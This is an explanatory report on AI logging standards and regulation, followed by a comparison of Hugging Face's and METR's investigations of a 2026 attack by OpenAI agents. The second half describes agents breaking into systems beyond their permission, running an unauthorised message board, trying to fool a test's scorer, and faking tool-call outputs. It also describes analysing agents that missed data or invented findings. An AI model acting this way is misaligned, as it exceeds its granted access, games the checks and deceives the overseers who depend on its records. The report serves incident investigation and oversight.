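Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents, but this duty doesn't cover logs of ordinary runs. Article 21 lets authorities demand the logs of high-risk systems from providers, but the Act gives users no right to see a log. A user in the EU could request a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. That request would probably cover a log linked to their account if the operator still has it.

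### The unfinished standards

Companies usually rely on technical standards to turn such general duties into specific requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system.

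European standards bodies are also drafting EN 18229-1, intended as an official standard for meeting the AI Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers how a provider should identify the events to log. The draft separates internal changes, such as in the system's performance, from external ones, such as in its users or environment. A web page that changed between two runs would presumably count as external.

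Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (5 June 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 was at the earlier enquiry stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, cites the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't confirm it. The page still lists the European version as a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives that version's publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

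Customers may demand logs before the law requires them. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that the AIUC-1 standard already requires tamper-evident logs of running systems and that insurers are starting to ask about them. Kuan plans to fund the project with a paid witness service, so he stands to gain from that demand.

### Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare case in which two outside parties investigated the same agents with different levels of access. Hugging Face worked mainly from its own server logs and what it could recover from the attackers. OpenAI, which had been running the agents, later gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research access to internal records.

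Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not name the model behind it. The company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) eleven days later. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, explains that the company retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from these logs and compared them with its own records.

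METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes much fuller access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They also received a copy of the main message board that the agents had set up without permission. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which the investigators reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files.

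| | Hugging Face | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Unknown on 16 July | About 95% an unreleased research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Number of agents | Describes "the agent" | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Apparent motive | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |

METR's extra access led it to a different view of the agents' motive from Hugging Face's. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and stealing solutions was a natural explanation. METR could also read what the agents wrote before acting, which showed that many had concluded their task was impossible and so were looking for a way to fool the scorer. The agents' messages to one another supported this explanation.

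METR could also test whether its records were complete, because it had two sets to compare. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that posted each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of those transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity there.

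Some of the gaps arose when an agent's software environment reset and erased recent entries. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Some agents had also communicated through channels that the copy of the board didn't cover.

At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had secretly run something else. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't query it or replay those agents' runs.

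Both investigations had trouble analysing the records they had. Hosted AI models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because they contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI turned the filters off. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of the agents doing this reading overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

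OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The first set of records had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied the much larger set after METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete.

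The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. In this case, METR's access depended on OpenAI's agreement. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.
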